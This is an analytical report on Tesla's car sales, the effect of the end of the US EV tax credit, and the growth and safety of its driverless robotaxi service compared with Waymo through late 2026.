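Critics who say Tesla has neglected its cars point first to a small model it never sold. In 2022 Moravy and the design chief, Franz von Holzhausen, persuaded a reluctant Musk that a small, inexpensive car and a robotaxi without a steering wheel could share a new platform. Tesla would build both on the same line. The press called the small car the "$25,000 Tesla". In early 2024 Tesla was telling suppliers to expect production to start in mid-2025, at 10,000 vehicles a week.

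In April 2024 Reuters reported that Tesla had cancelled the small car and would use the car's chassis for the robotaxi. The next day Musk announced a date for unveiling the robotaxi. Later that month Tesla promised "more affordable" cars based on its existing models. Lambert called the result "a stripped-down Model Y".

Tesla may have given up roughly $2.3 billion a year in gross profit by not building a $25,000 small car. This estimate assumes that it would have built 10,000 a week, or 520,000 a year, sold them all at that price, and made about $4,500 on each, based on its 18.1% gross margin on cars in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla would need about 285,000 robotaxis to earn as much, if each earned the $8,200 a year assumed earlier.

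That estimate is favorable to the small car. To keep the same margin, Tesla would have had to build it for about $20,500, or 40% less than its average direct cost in that quarter. Many buyers would have chosen it over a Model 3 or Model Y, on which Tesla makes about $7,600 per car. If more than about 60% of the small car's buyers would otherwise have bought one of those models, Tesla would have earned less than it did without the small car. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the new production line.

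Tesla can also answer that it has given buyers new choices without a wholly new model. It has introduced cheaper, simpler versions of the Model 3 and Model Y, as well as the Model Y L, a longer Model Y with six seats. These cost much less to develop than a new car and help use spare factory capacity.

In October 2026 Tesla's order backlog was at its highest for four years. This is the best evidence against the charge of neglect, because it suggests that customers still want the cars Tesla already makes. It isn't conclusive, though, since a backlog also grows when a factory falls behind, and management said that month that production was the main limit on deliveries. The backlog also doesn't show how much profit the orders will bring, which matters because many may be for the cheapest versions.

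Seth Goldstein of the research firm Morningstar raised his valuation of Tesla in October even though the outlook for deliveries had weakened. He expected more drivers to use FSD and Tesla to spend less on long-term assets than he had previously assumed (Goldstein, 2026, *Tesla Earnings*). On that view, Tesla can become more valuable while its car sales slow, but only if enough people keep buying cars to run the software.

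### Winding down the Cybertruck

In early November 2026, Musk announced that Tesla would wind down Cybertruck production at its Texas factory around mid-2027 "to make room for increased Cybercab production". The pickup was already selling badly. Americans bought 11,586 of them in the first nine months of 2026, 28% fewer than a year earlier, according to Cox Automotive figures in International Business Times' *Musk's Companies Are Under the Spotlight After the Midterms* (2026). Third-quarter sales fell by about 20%, to 4,323.

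Critics can fairly call the Cybertruck a failed product, though Musk's argument that Tesla has a better use for the space is also reasonable. Tesla loses few sales through the decision, since US Cybertruck sales over nine months were equal to less than 1% of the company's worldwide deliveries in the same period.

The wind-down also leaves Tesla more dependent on the ageing Model 3 and Model Y. The Roadster, which Lambert had listed among the delayed models in August, appeared in October, but an expensive sports car will add little to the sales of a company that needs to sell well over a million cars a year. Unless Tesla announces another model, the Model 3 and Model Y will have to provide almost all of its car sales while the Cybercab fleet grows.

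## How far the end of the tax credit explains Tesla's weaker sales

Tesla delivered about 153,000 fewer cars in 2025 than in 2024, and about 110,000 of that shortfall came in the first half of the year, when American buyers could still claim the full EV tax credit. The end of the credit therefore doesn't fit the dates well as the main cause of the decline, which makes it harder to attribute the weakness critics see in Tesla's car business more to federal policy than to its cars. Losing the credit did hurt American sales from October 2025, perhaps by around a fifth, but only a little more than a third of Tesla's cars went to American buyers that year.

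### What Congress changed

The federal government offered separate tax credits for new electric cars, used ones, and vehicles bought by businesses. Leased cars qualified for the business credit because the leasing company owns them, and the company could pass the saving on through lower monthly payments. To qualify for the new-car credit, a car sold to a private buyer had to meet a price limit and rules about where it and its parts were made. Leased cars were exempt from all these requirements, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Ending Tax Credit Could Cut EV Sales 27%*.

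The act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 ended all three credits for vehicles acquired after 30 September. According to the IRS's *FAQs for modification of sections 25C, 25D, 25E, 30C, 30D, 45L, 45W* (2025), a buyer had to sign a binding contract and make a payment by that date, but a small deposit or a trade-in was enough, and the car could arrive later. Some of the cars that Tesla delivered in the last quarter of 2025 may therefore still have qualified. The first quarter of 2026 was the first almost entirely without the credit.

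The same act also removed the fines for breaking federal fuel-economy rules, which is a large part of why demand for Tesla's regulatory credits fell. Under the old statute, a carmaker owed $5 for every tenth of a mile per gallon by which its fleet missed the standard, multiplied by the number of cars. A company that sold a million cars and missed by two miles per gallon owed $100 million, so it had reason to pay Tesla less than that for credits to cover the gap. Congress replaced the $5 with "$0.00", according to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile, a trade-law website. The standards remain in force, as the law firm Sidley points out in *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, but a company that misses them owes nothing.

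Regulators also applied the change retroactively, telling carmakers they would face no fines for any year since the 2022 model year, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, had paid $190.7 million for missing the standards in 2019 and 2020. In December 2025 the administration announced that it would also loosen the standards to levels that petrol and diesel cars could meet, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces the Reset of Corporate Average Fuel Economy* (2025). Tesla's income from selling credits has shrunk but not disappeared, because it can still sell them under other schemes.

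Losing that income reduces Tesla's profit but doesn't make anyone less likely to buy a Tesla. It may help Tesla's American sales, because rivals now have less reason to sell electric cars at a loss. Karl Brauer, an analyst at the car-search site iSeeCars, told Carscoops that the industry had lost both "the carrot" of the incentives and "the stick" of the penalties.

### Buyers who bought early

Anyone planning to buy an electric car soon had a good reason to do so before the $7,500 tax credit ended. Buying early raises sales before the deadline and lowers them afterwards, even if just as many people want the car. Tesla's worldwide deliveries followed this pattern in late 2025.

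| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | Change | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 386,810 | 336,681 | −13.0% | 358,023 | +6.3% |
| April–June | 443,956 | 384,122 | −13.5% | 480,126 | +25.0% |
| July–September | 462,890 | 497,099 | +7.4% | 486,532 | −2.1% |
| October–December | 495,570 | 418,227 | −15.6% | | |
| Full year | 1,789,226 | 1,636,129 | −8.6% | | |

Tesla delivered more cars in the third quarter of 2025 than in any other quarter to date. It built 447,450 cars in those three months (Tesla, 2025) and sold almost 50,000 more from stock to help meet the rush to buy before the tax credit ended. Deliveries then fell by nearly 79,000 in the fourth quarter. Either quarter alone is a misleading measure of demand, too high in the third and too low in the fourth.

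Combining the third and fourth quarters removes most of the distortion, since a car bought in September instead of November is still counted in the same total. Tesla delivered 915,326 cars in the second half of 2025, 4.5% fewer than in the second half of 2024. Deliveries had fallen 13.2% in the first half. Even if the loss of the credit caused the entire second-half decline, it would account for only 28% of the year's decline.

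This method misses people who bought in 2025 but would otherwise have bought in 2026. Researchers at UC Davis found that some Californians did this, which inflated sales in the second half of 2025. But even if 20,000 of Tesla's sales in that half had been moved forward from 2026, sales without them would have fallen only 6.6%, half the rate of the first six months.

Comparing the full years before and after the deadline gives a similar answer. From October 2025 to September 2026, Tesla delivered 1.74 million cars across all its markets, 1.7% more than in the last twelve months of the credit, even though the earlier period included the rush to buy before the deadline. That total can't show how many cars Tesla would have sold had the credit survived.

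### What the credit was worth in sales

Roughly seven in ten people who claimed the credit would have bought an electric car anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Perspectives on Electric Vehicle Tax Credits*. That report draws partly on an earlier version of *The Effects of “Buy American”* by Allcott, Kane and colleagues (2026). Allcott and colleagues estimate that the government spent $32,100 for every additional electric car. If each claimant received the full $7,500, the government subsidized about 4.3 cars for each one added, so the credit persuaded about 23% of claimants to buy an electric car.

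Two members of that team, Joseph Shapiro and Felix Tintelnot, had forecast that ending the credit could cut electric-car sales by up to 27%, Kelley Blue Book reported. The UC Davis team instead used a survey, carried out shortly before the credit ended, and estimated the loss at around 20% for both first-time and repeat buyers. The agreement is encouraging, but several of these figures come from the same group of economists, and survey respondents don't always do what they say they will.

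New Zealand, which stopped paying its own rebate for electric cars at the end of 2023, is a harsher precedent. *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy* (2026) compares its sales with those in the Australian state of Queensland. New Zealand's monthly registrations fell by about 72% relative to Queensland's (their logarithm fell by 1.35, against 0.09 in Queensland). Part of that fall was the reversal of an earlier rush to buy before the rebate ended, according to the study, so 72% isn't a good estimate of the lasting loss. But registrations later recovered only to about 1,490 a month, less than half the 2023 average, so not all of the fall was temporary.

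The fall in American electric-car sales has been closer to the milder forecasts. Sales fell 28% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, from 296,304 to 212,600, according to EVMagz's *U.S. EV Sales Fall 28% in Q1 After Tax Credit Expiry* (2026). This comparison is useful because the credit was available in early 2025 and Congress had not yet voted to end it. The 39.5% fall in the third quarter, reported in Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026), is much less useful because it compares an ordinary summer with the previous summer's rush to buy before the credit ended.

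Tesla does not publish deliveries by country, so the split below is rough and relies on estimates of its American sales. Kelley Blue Book's *EV Sales Crashed as 2025 Ended* puts American sales at 589,160 for 2025. The 2026 figures come from Cox Automotive, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *特斯拉2026年第三季度美国电动汽车销量达14.4万辆，超越其他品牌总和* (2026). The last column is Tesla's worldwide deliveries minus the American estimate.

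| Period | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Average quarter of 2025 | 147,000 | 262,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 125,000 | 355,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 144,000 | 342,000 |

In the second and third quarters of 2026, Tesla's American sales were about 9% below their 2025 average, while its sales elsewhere were 33% above. If losing the credit reduces sales by 20%, Tesla would have sold about 67,000 more cars in the United States over those six months had the credit survived. If it reduces them by 27%, Tesla would have sold about 99,000 more. The loss is serious, equal to 7% to 10% of Tesla's total deliveries in the period, but growth abroad more than made up for it.

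Delivery figures also don't measure any loss Tesla took through lower prices. UC Davis points out that subsidies tend to raise the prices sellers charge, so when a subsidy ends, a seller can keep some buyers by giving up part of that increase. Tesla introduced cheaper versions of the Model 3 and Model Y around the time the credit ended, according to CBT News' *Tesla posts record Q3 revenue, profit falls short of expectations*. Each one sold in place of a more expensive version still counts as one delivery but brings in less money.

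### The decline before the credit ended

American sales of electric cars grew by 7% in 2024 and by 1.5% in the first half of 2025, while Tesla's fell. The credit was available throughout, so Tesla must have been losing ground for other reasons. Its American sales peaked at around 671,000 in 2023 and were about 82,000 lower in 2025. Its worldwide deliveries fell by about 172,000 over the same period, so more than half of the decline happened in countries where the American credit never applied.

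*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, by four Yale economists (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known attempt to measure another cause, Musk's partisanship. The economists used monthly registrations in every American county from March 2020 to April 2025 and compared counties by how heavily they voted Democratic, before and after October 2022. That month Musk completed his purchase of Twitter and, in their view, became a much more partisan figure. In polls, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025.

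Tesla sales were already growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not have worked. The economists dealt with this in two ways. First, they assumed that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line and measured how far sales departed from it. Second, they compared Teslas with other electric cars and hybrids in the same counties, so that a general shift towards greener cars among Democrats would cancel out. The second method needs an estimate of how many lost Tesla buyers chose one of those other cars. The economists assumed that all of them did, because the first method had suggested that almost all did.

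Gillingham and colleagues estimate that, without the reaction to Musk, Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025, or 67% to 83% more than it did. They estimate that by early 2025 its monthly sales would have been about 150% higher.

Industry analysts who spoke to Axios for *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) doubted the study's estimates of Tesla's lost sales. The upper estimate implies that Tesla would have sold about 1.1 million cars a year in the United States, far more than its actual peak of 671,000. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced that many, which may be true, but it would also have needed to find enough buyers.

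Competition is a larger problem. The study's second method assumes that only Musk changed Tesla's appeal, relative to other electric cars and hybrids, differently for Democrats and Republicans. But the number of plug-in models available to American buyers rose from 79 in mid-2022 to 152 by the end of 2025, according to Atlas EV Hub, which tracks the market. If the new models appealed most to people who already wanted an electric car, and those people lived mainly in Democratic counties, the estimate of Musk's effect would include sales that Hyundai or General Motors won on merit. The finding that Musk hurt Tesla's sales is still convincing, particularly as the partisan gap widened in late 2024, when he was campaigning for Trump, but the estimated loss probably includes some sales lost to ordinary competition.

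Tesla faced growing competition in the United States, where General Motors sold 169,887 electric cars in 2025, 48% more than the year before. Tesla still had the two best-selling electric models by a wide margin, but the Model Y and Model 3 made up 93% of its American sales, and it had no third mass-market car. The effects of Tesla's ageing range and the new competition are hard to separate, because an old model loses buyers faster when there are more new ones to compare it with.

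The American tax credit can't explain Tesla's troubles in China. Tesla's main rival abroad was BYD, which competes with it in China and Europe and sold about 620,000 more electric cars than Tesla in 2025. BYD can't explain much of Tesla's American decline, though, because it sells almost no passenger cars in the United States, where tariffs keep Chinese-made cars out.

After the credit ended, several of Tesla's American rivals did worse than Tesla. In October 2025 Tesla's American sales were down 23.6% from a year earlier, while sales of all electric cars were down 30.3%, according to Kelley Blue Book's *New-Vehicle Average Transaction Price Declines in October as EV Sales Stall* (2025). In January 2026 registrations fell by 26% for Tesla, 55% for Chevrolet and 67% for Ford, Carscoops reported. Tesla's share of the American electric-car market had risen to about 55% by the third quarter.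 Ending the credit shrank the market but also weakened the companies that had been taking Tesla's customers.

### Why early 2026 looked so weak

Tesla's deliveries rose 6% in the first quarter of 2026, but this did little to ease pessimism about the company in April. One reason was that deliveries had been weak a year earlier, when Tesla stopped its production lines to switch to a redesigned Model Y and faced the backlash against Musk. Deliveries were still 7% lower than in the first quarter of 2024, before either problem.

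The other reason was the quarter's surplus of 50,363 cars, which suggested that Tesla had misjudged demand. Later figures make the surplus look less serious. Tesla delivered 28,368 more cars than it built in the second quarter and 22,141 more in the third (Tesla, 2026). It had cleared the whole surplus by the end of September, as Lambert (2026) noted in *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2026 deliveries slip 2% to 486,532, but beat estimates*.

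The surplus also made the later recovery look stronger than it was. Deliveries rose 36% between the first quarter and the third, but production rose only 14%. Over the nine months, Tesla built almost exactly as many cars as it delivered, about 1.32 million. Demand was therefore stronger in the spring than the deliveries suggested, and it grew more steadily afterwards.

### What brought buyers back

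Europe contributed most to Tesla's sales recovery in 2026. Tesla's registrations in the European Union rose by about two-thirds in the first eight months of the year, and the Model Y became the best-selling car of any kind in France, according to Reuters' *Tesla quarterly deliveries beat as Europe demand recovers* (2026). The rise is partly a return to normal after 2025, when anger at Musk helped push European sales down, and partly the result of a growing market. Europeans bought a record number of electric cars in September, while North American sales were 44% below their level during the rush a year earlier, according to Lewis's *Europe's EV sales soar as North America drops 44%* (2026).

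Fox Business' *Tesla posts stronger-than-expected quarterly deliveries* (2026) described demand in China as weaker, and exports from the Shanghai factory nearly doubled in July and August. Since many of the factory's cars leave the country, high output there is poor evidence that Chinese buyers are returning.

Rising fuel prices gave people in the United States a new reason to go electric, but they should have helped every brand. Tesla's American sales rose 15% between the second and third quarters, while those of all other brands combined fell about 3%, so something specific to Tesla also contributed. Possible causes include the cheaper versions of its cars and the withdrawal of rivals that no longer had credits or fines to consider.

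Supporters prefer to credit Tesla's driving software, FSD. Seth Goldstein of Morningstar told Reuters that it was a "differentiator" that led people to choose a Tesla. It could also help explain the recovery in Europe, where Reuters reported that analysts expected further approvals of the software to lift sales. But its effect there is hard to isolate, because European sales were recovering while approvals were still arriving country by country. Over the same months, the backlash was fading and the redesigned Model Y was on sale throughout. High use of the software shows that Tesla's buyers like it, but many of them might have bought the car without it.

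Musk said in October that demand was growing quickly and that Tesla aimed to build 5 million cars a year by around 2030, according to 时代周报's *特斯拉Q3交付超48.6万辆，马斯克：到2030年前后年产达500万辆* (2026). Production was already the main limit on deliveries, even though Tesla built only 457,387 Model 3s and Model Ys in the third quarter, well below its listed capacity of about 550,000. Something other than the assembly lines, such as battery cells, may have limited production, or the spare capacity may have been in the wrong region.

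Analysts expected Tesla to deliver 1.82 million cars in 2026, up from a June forecast of 1.65 million. To meet the higher forecast, Tesla would need to deliver about 495,000 cars in the fourth quarter, and it no longer has a surplus to draw on. Avoiding a third annual decline looks easy, since that would take only 311,448 deliveries.

Tesla's deliveries recovered almost to their quarterly record without the credit. Deliveries of the Model 3 and Model Y were only 0.6% lower than during the rush to buy before the credit ended, and most of the small overall shortfall came from the Cybertruck and Tesla's other minor models. The recovery weakens the claims that Tesla's car business is collapsing and that the company turned to robotaxis because it could no longer sell cars.

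Tesla's supporters can't count the recovery in sales as growth, because it only returned deliveries to their 2023 level. Tesla delivered 1,324,681 cars in the first nine months of 2026 and 1,324,074 in the same months of 2023. In those three years it released new versions of its cars, cut prices and improved its software, while worldwide sales of electric cars grew considerably. The recovery also came mainly from outside the United States, but the driverless service that is meant to make each Tesla more valuable operates only inside the country.

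### Data that could separate the causes

Tesla's own order records would be the most direct evidence, because they show when each customer ordered, where they live, what they paid and whether they had owned a Tesla before. If customers had simply bought earlier to get the credit, orders would fall and then recover after a few months. If the end of the credit had caused a lasting loss of sales, orders would stay low among the buyers who had depended on it.

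Outsiders could estimate the credit's effect fairly closely from registrations. The Yale data stop in April 2025, five months before the credit ended. If someone extended them through 2026, a loss caused by the credit should appear in Republican and Democratic counties alike, while a reaction to Musk should remain concentrated in Democratic ones. The credit's income limit offers another test. Households above it could not claim the credit on a purchase, so if their purchases fell as much as other households' after September 2025, something besides the credit was responsible. Researchers would have to leave out leases, which the limit did not cover.

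The staggered approval of Tesla's FSD software across Europe is close to a natural experiment. Comparing Tesla's monthly registrations in each country before and after FSD became available there, alongside sales of other electric cars, would show whether approval brings in new buyers. All of these comparisons would need to account for prices, because Tesla can keep deliveries steady for a while by charging less for each car.

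## How fast the driverless service has grown, and how it compares with Waymo

Tesla's driverless service grew from six areas in July 2026 to eight by early December, while its total mileage rose from 380,000 to as much as 10 million. Tesla still missed most of its expansion targets for the year, and Waymo remained much larger nationally.

### The 2026 targets

In January 2026 Tesla planned to open in seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June: Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Las Vegas, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. It met that date only in Dallas and Houston. It opened in Miami on 3 July and in Orlando and Tampa on 21 July. By early December it had not opened in Phoenix or Las Vegas, although Nevada had approved the service in August.

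By April, Tesla had dropped the end-of-June date from its written plans. Its first-quarter update marked the five remaining areas "Preparations Underway", with no dates and no announcement of a delay.

In November Tesla added Fort Worth and San Antonio, which were not on the January list, bringing the total to eight driverless areas, or seven if Dallas and Fort Worth count as one metropolitan area, as they do in federal statistics. All are in Texas and Florida, which restrict self-driving cars less than most states. Musk had spoken in April of "a dozen or so states" by the end of the year, so Tesla came much closer to its target for cities than for states.

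In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still puts a safety driver in every car. California allows driverless taxis, and Waymo runs them in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, so state law alone can't explain why Tesla has none there.

Tesla has also delayed driverless software for its customers' cars. Musk had thought it might arrive by the end of 2026, but Tesla now aims for the second quarter of 2027, and only for cars that join the Robotaxi fleet and stay inside its service areas, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026).

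### Paid miles

In July Tesla reported 2.5 million paid miles, of which 380,000 were driverless, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. A person supervised the other 85%.

Total paid miles can move differently from driverless miles. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles*, a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, put the total at 2.4 million for the second quarter, about 41% more than for the first. That implies about 1.7 million at the end of March and 700,000 more over the next three months. Fortune (2026) put the total at just over 800,000 in mid-January, so Tesla added roughly 900,000 in the eleven weeks to the end of March. These rough figures suggest that paid driving slowed in the spring, even though Tesla said its driverless miles were growing by more than 10% a week at the time. Tesla may have been cutting back supervised rides as it introduced driverless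 ones.

### Driverless miles

TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported that Tesla's driverless total passed 1 million around the start of September. The total was about 2 million by the end of that month, according to 苏, and just over 3.3 million when Tesla published its results on 21 October.

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous miles". It gave no further details, and Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the figure included supervised rides or earlier road tests.

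The earlier figures make 10 million driverless miles plausible. Between late July and late October the total grew by about 18% a week on average, and at that rate it would have reached almost 9 million by 2 December. If the 10 million includes the 2.1 million supervised paid miles that Tesla had reported by July, at most 7.9 million were driverless. A total of 7.9 million would still be more than twice the October figure.

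Growth at this rate can't last long. A service that grew 18% a week for a year would grow to more than 5,000 times its original size. Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, told investors in July that growth was "literally exponential" and that outsiders found it hard to grasp because it was still at an early stage. He may be right about the next few months, but it is hard to predict from the growth rate how large the service will be when it levels off.

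Tesla's driverless service is also concentrated in Austin. Tesla drove 558,000 driverless miles nationwide in its best week up to mid-October, and 438,000 in Austin in the week ending 18 October, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Austin therefore accounted for nearly four-fifths of the service. Dallas came second, with 608,130 driverless miles from its launch in April to 18 October, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (IT之家, 2026). Launches in Houston and three Florida cities had added few miles.

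### Cars registered in Texas

New Texas rules took effect on 28 May 2026 and produced the first official count of Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla had registered 42 cars in the state and Waymo 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Tesla's number then rose almost fiftyfold in six months.

| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | Model Ys | Tesla total in Texas |
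|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 45 | about 375 | about 420 |
| 21 October | 449 | 362 | 811 |
| 10 November | 573 | 729 | 1,302 |
| 17 November | 773 | 734 | 1,507 |
| 4 December | 1,224 | 734 | 1,958 |

Since mid-November all the growth has come from Cybercabs, which Tesla registers in large batches. It added none in the first half of November, then 200 on 17 November and 285 on 26 November. Registering that many cars takes far less time than putting them into service.

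Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that by late November riders had logged trips in or sightings of only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs then registered. Riders don't log every car, so more than 518 may have been working. But Robotaxi Tracker, which combines riders' reports with public data, counted a little over 1,300 cars in all of Tesla's cities at the start of December, hundreds fewer than Tesla had registered in Texas alone.

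Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week. Even if all of those miles were in Texas, the 811 cars registered there would have averaged 98 miles a day each. Waymo's cars averaged about 159 miles a day in the spring, based on 3.9 million miles a week and a fleet of 3,500. Either many of Tesla's registered cars were parked or the working ones drove much less than Waymo's, despite Elluswamy's claim of near-continuous driving. Some of the registered cars were probably too new to have driven much.

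Waymo's average also helps in judging Tesla's business case, because the earlier illustration of one robotaxi's profit assumed 164 miles a day and Waymo's fleet of thousands comes close to that. The average doesn't show how many of Waymo's miles were driven with a paying rider.

### What Tesla says is holding it back

Musk said in July that reliability was the only real constraint on how fast Tesla could expand. He described the work as a "march of nines", according to the call transcript from Tesla (2026). The phrase refers to the nines in a figure such as 99.999%, where each additional nine makes failures ten times rarer.

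Musk didn't specify what he was counting, but if it was miles, 99.999% reliability means one failure every 100,000 miles. At that rate, Tesla would have had five or six failures in its best October week, and a service of Waymo's size would have 39 a week. If a fleet grows tenfold, its reliability must rise to 99.9999% to keep the number of failures the same. Musk added that if Tesla injured even one person, it would be worldwide news and regulators would "immediately clamp down", so the company has a commercial as well as an ethical reason for caution.

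Many failures don't involve a crash. A driverless car may stop and block the road if its software can't handle a situation or if it loses the connection that Starlink is meant to protect. Nobody inside a Cybercab can drive it away. Taneja, the finance chief, said Tesla also wanted to fix problems in its daily operations while the fleet was small.

Tesla expects much of the improvement to come from V15, the next version of its software. Elluswamy divided the work into about seven parallel projects and said the taxis were already running early versions that included 40% of it. He expected the full version to make the cars "ridiculously safe and capable". Tesla has made similar promises about earlier versions, but this one is easier to check because the company now publishes driverless mileage every week.

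Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* that Tesla is also making its own maps to correct mistakes with speed limits and parking, years after Musk called self-driving systems that depend on maps brittle. Better maps could help with drop-offs, but they could also weaken Tesla's claim that new cities need almost no extra work, unless its customers' cars can collect most of the map data as they drive.

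Some obstacles are outside Tesla's control. When an analyst asked in July about state rules on sensors, Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, called developments in New Jersey "a little bit disheartening". He argued that regulators should set a performance standard and let companies decide how to meet it. A state that required lidar would exclude every robotaxi Tesla now makes, however well it drove.

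### What riders report

Early Cybercab passengers in Austin found the ride smooth but complained of long waits, drop-offs in the wrong place and trouble with the doors. The waits are not surprising, because Tesla has few cars for the area it serves. Its eight driverless areas cover about 1,620 square miles, and Robotaxi Tracker lists about 1,300 cars. That is fewer than one per square mile, even before excluding cars that are in California or already carrying passengers.

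Long waits can also be a sign of strong demand, which Musk predicted. The number of rides each car gives would show which explanation is right. Tesla needs more cars if people wait even though the cars are busy all day. If cars drive around empty while people wait, Tesla has put the cars in the wrong places or made the service area too large.

The size of the service area also matters, because trips must start and end inside it. Austin's area covers 690 square miles, and Houston's has grown from about 24 in April to 254. Orlando and Tampa have only about 25 each, too small for many everyday journeys. In November, Tesla began running the service around the clock in all eight areas.

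### Waymo's lead

Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in June, with 3,500 cars in 11 cities, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). By October it was in 15 American cities and still reported "more than 500,000" weekly rides, so either its ridership had grown little since June or it had chosen not to update the number.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
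| Driverless service | 8 areas in Texas and Florida (December) | 15 US cities (October) |
| Driverless miles a week | 558,000 (best week to mid-October) | 3.9 million (average, April–June) |
| Total driverless miles | Up to 10 million (December) | 271.3 million (June) |
| Paid rides a week | No comparable figure | More than 500,000 (October) |
| Fleet | About 1,300, including supervised cars (December) | 3,500 (June) |
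| Main sensors | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar |

Waymo drove about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla. Lambert found that Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did in its entire network. Waymo drives about 7.8 miles for every paid ride, including the empty miles between riders. At the same ratio, Tesla would have given about 72,000 paid rides in its best October week.

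Tesla's driverless service is growing faster than Waymo's. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, reaching that total by 2020, while Tesla has announced the same number less than a year after its first driverless rides. The comparison overstates Tesla's advantage, because Waymo had to work out how to build a robotaxi when nobody had done it, and Tesla's total excludes the billions of miles its customers drove with FSD while the software was improving.

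The results so far don't settle whether robotaxis need lidar. Tesla has shown that cars with only cameras can carry passengers without a supervisor in the car, which many experts had doubted. Waymo's more expensive equipment, which includes lidar, has worked on a much larger scale and in more varied cities. If Tesla reaches Waymo's size with a similar safety record, the case for lidar will look much weaker.

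Other companies besides Waymo are also ahead of Tesla in some respects. The June ranking that Axios reported put Tesla fifth in the world, behind Waymo and three Chinese companies (Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide) that were expanding in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel and uses lidar, began charging for rides in August in Las Vegas, where Tesla had meant to be by June.

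### Whether Tesla has overtaken Waymo in Texas

Tesla first passed Waymo in Texas registrations on 10 November, by 1,302 cars to 1,297. Waymo briefly regained the lead, but a batch of 200 Cybercabs put Tesla ahead again on 17 November, by 1,507 to 1,321. These counts are weak evidence of how the two services compare, because Tesla appears to have hundreds of registered cars that are not yet in service, and more than half of its Texas cars have only two seats. They also cover only Texas, where Tesla has concentrated its fleet, while Waymo's largest markets are in Arizona and California.

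Musk made a stronger claim in October, when a chart put Tesla's weekly driverless mileage in Austin at 438,000 and Waymo's at 406,000. He wrote that it "was never a real contest". The chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so Waymo may have been driving more by October. But Tesla's Austin mileage had risen 30% in a single week, so if Tesla wasn't ahead there in October, it may well have been by December.

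Waymo's mileage for October to December, due around the end of March 2027, will allow a fair comparison of the two companies in Austin over the same weeks. Tesla's national mileage could come close to Waymo's soon after that period. If all of Tesla's 10 million miles were driverless, its cars were probably driving about 1.5 million miles a week at the start of December. Another six weeks of 18% weekly growth would take Tesla past the 3.9 million a week that Waymo averaged in the spring, but it would need about 3,500 working cars, assuming each drove as much as one of Waymo's.

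Paid driverless rides per week in each city would be a better measure than miles, because a company can add miles by sending out empty cars. Typical waiting times would show whether people could rely on the service. Tesla has both figures and could publish them.

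## Whether the driverless cars are safe enough

Tesla has reported more crashes per driverless mile than human drivers are usually estimated to have, although almost none of its crashes injured anyone and the comparison is partly unfair to Tesla. Its cars have not yet driven far enough to show whether they kill or seriously injure people less often than human drivers do.

### How the car drives

Eight cameras around the car film the road. A neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write, turns their video into commands to steer, accelerate and brake. Tesla trains the network on recordings of people driving, until its output resembles what a good driver did in the same situation. Tesla adds local examples to prepare the software for a new region. Elluswamy said in April that the European version of FSD had the same architecture and training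 procedure as the American one, with more European data.

A network trained this way can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for. But when it makes a mistake, engineers can't find a faulty rule and correct it, so they need a lot of testing to learn how often mistakes happen.

Much of that testing relies on simulations that Tesla runs after a test driver takes over, and these simulations now use neural networks too. If a simulator misrepresents something rare, such as a child running out from behind a bus, Tesla could wrongly conclude that the car would have coped. On the April call, an analyst asked how far the cars drove between interventions, accidents and deaths. Elluswamy said Tesla tracked all of these, but he gave no figures, according to Alvarez's transcript.

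Musk said on the same call that it wouldn't be right to deploy driverless cars on a very large scale before Tesla had finished V15, its software overhaul, because the company already knew of changes that would make the cars safer. He didn't define "very large." By early December, Tesla had registered almost 2,000 cars in Texas.

### When remote staff take over

A car programmed to be cautious sometimes stops and does not continue. Musk described some cars as scared to cross railway lines, and said that about a dozen had once queued behind a bus that could not move because a Waymo had crashed into it. When a car is stuck, Tesla's remote staff can steer, brake and accelerate it. The engineering standard for automated driving distinguishes this remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person only advises the software.

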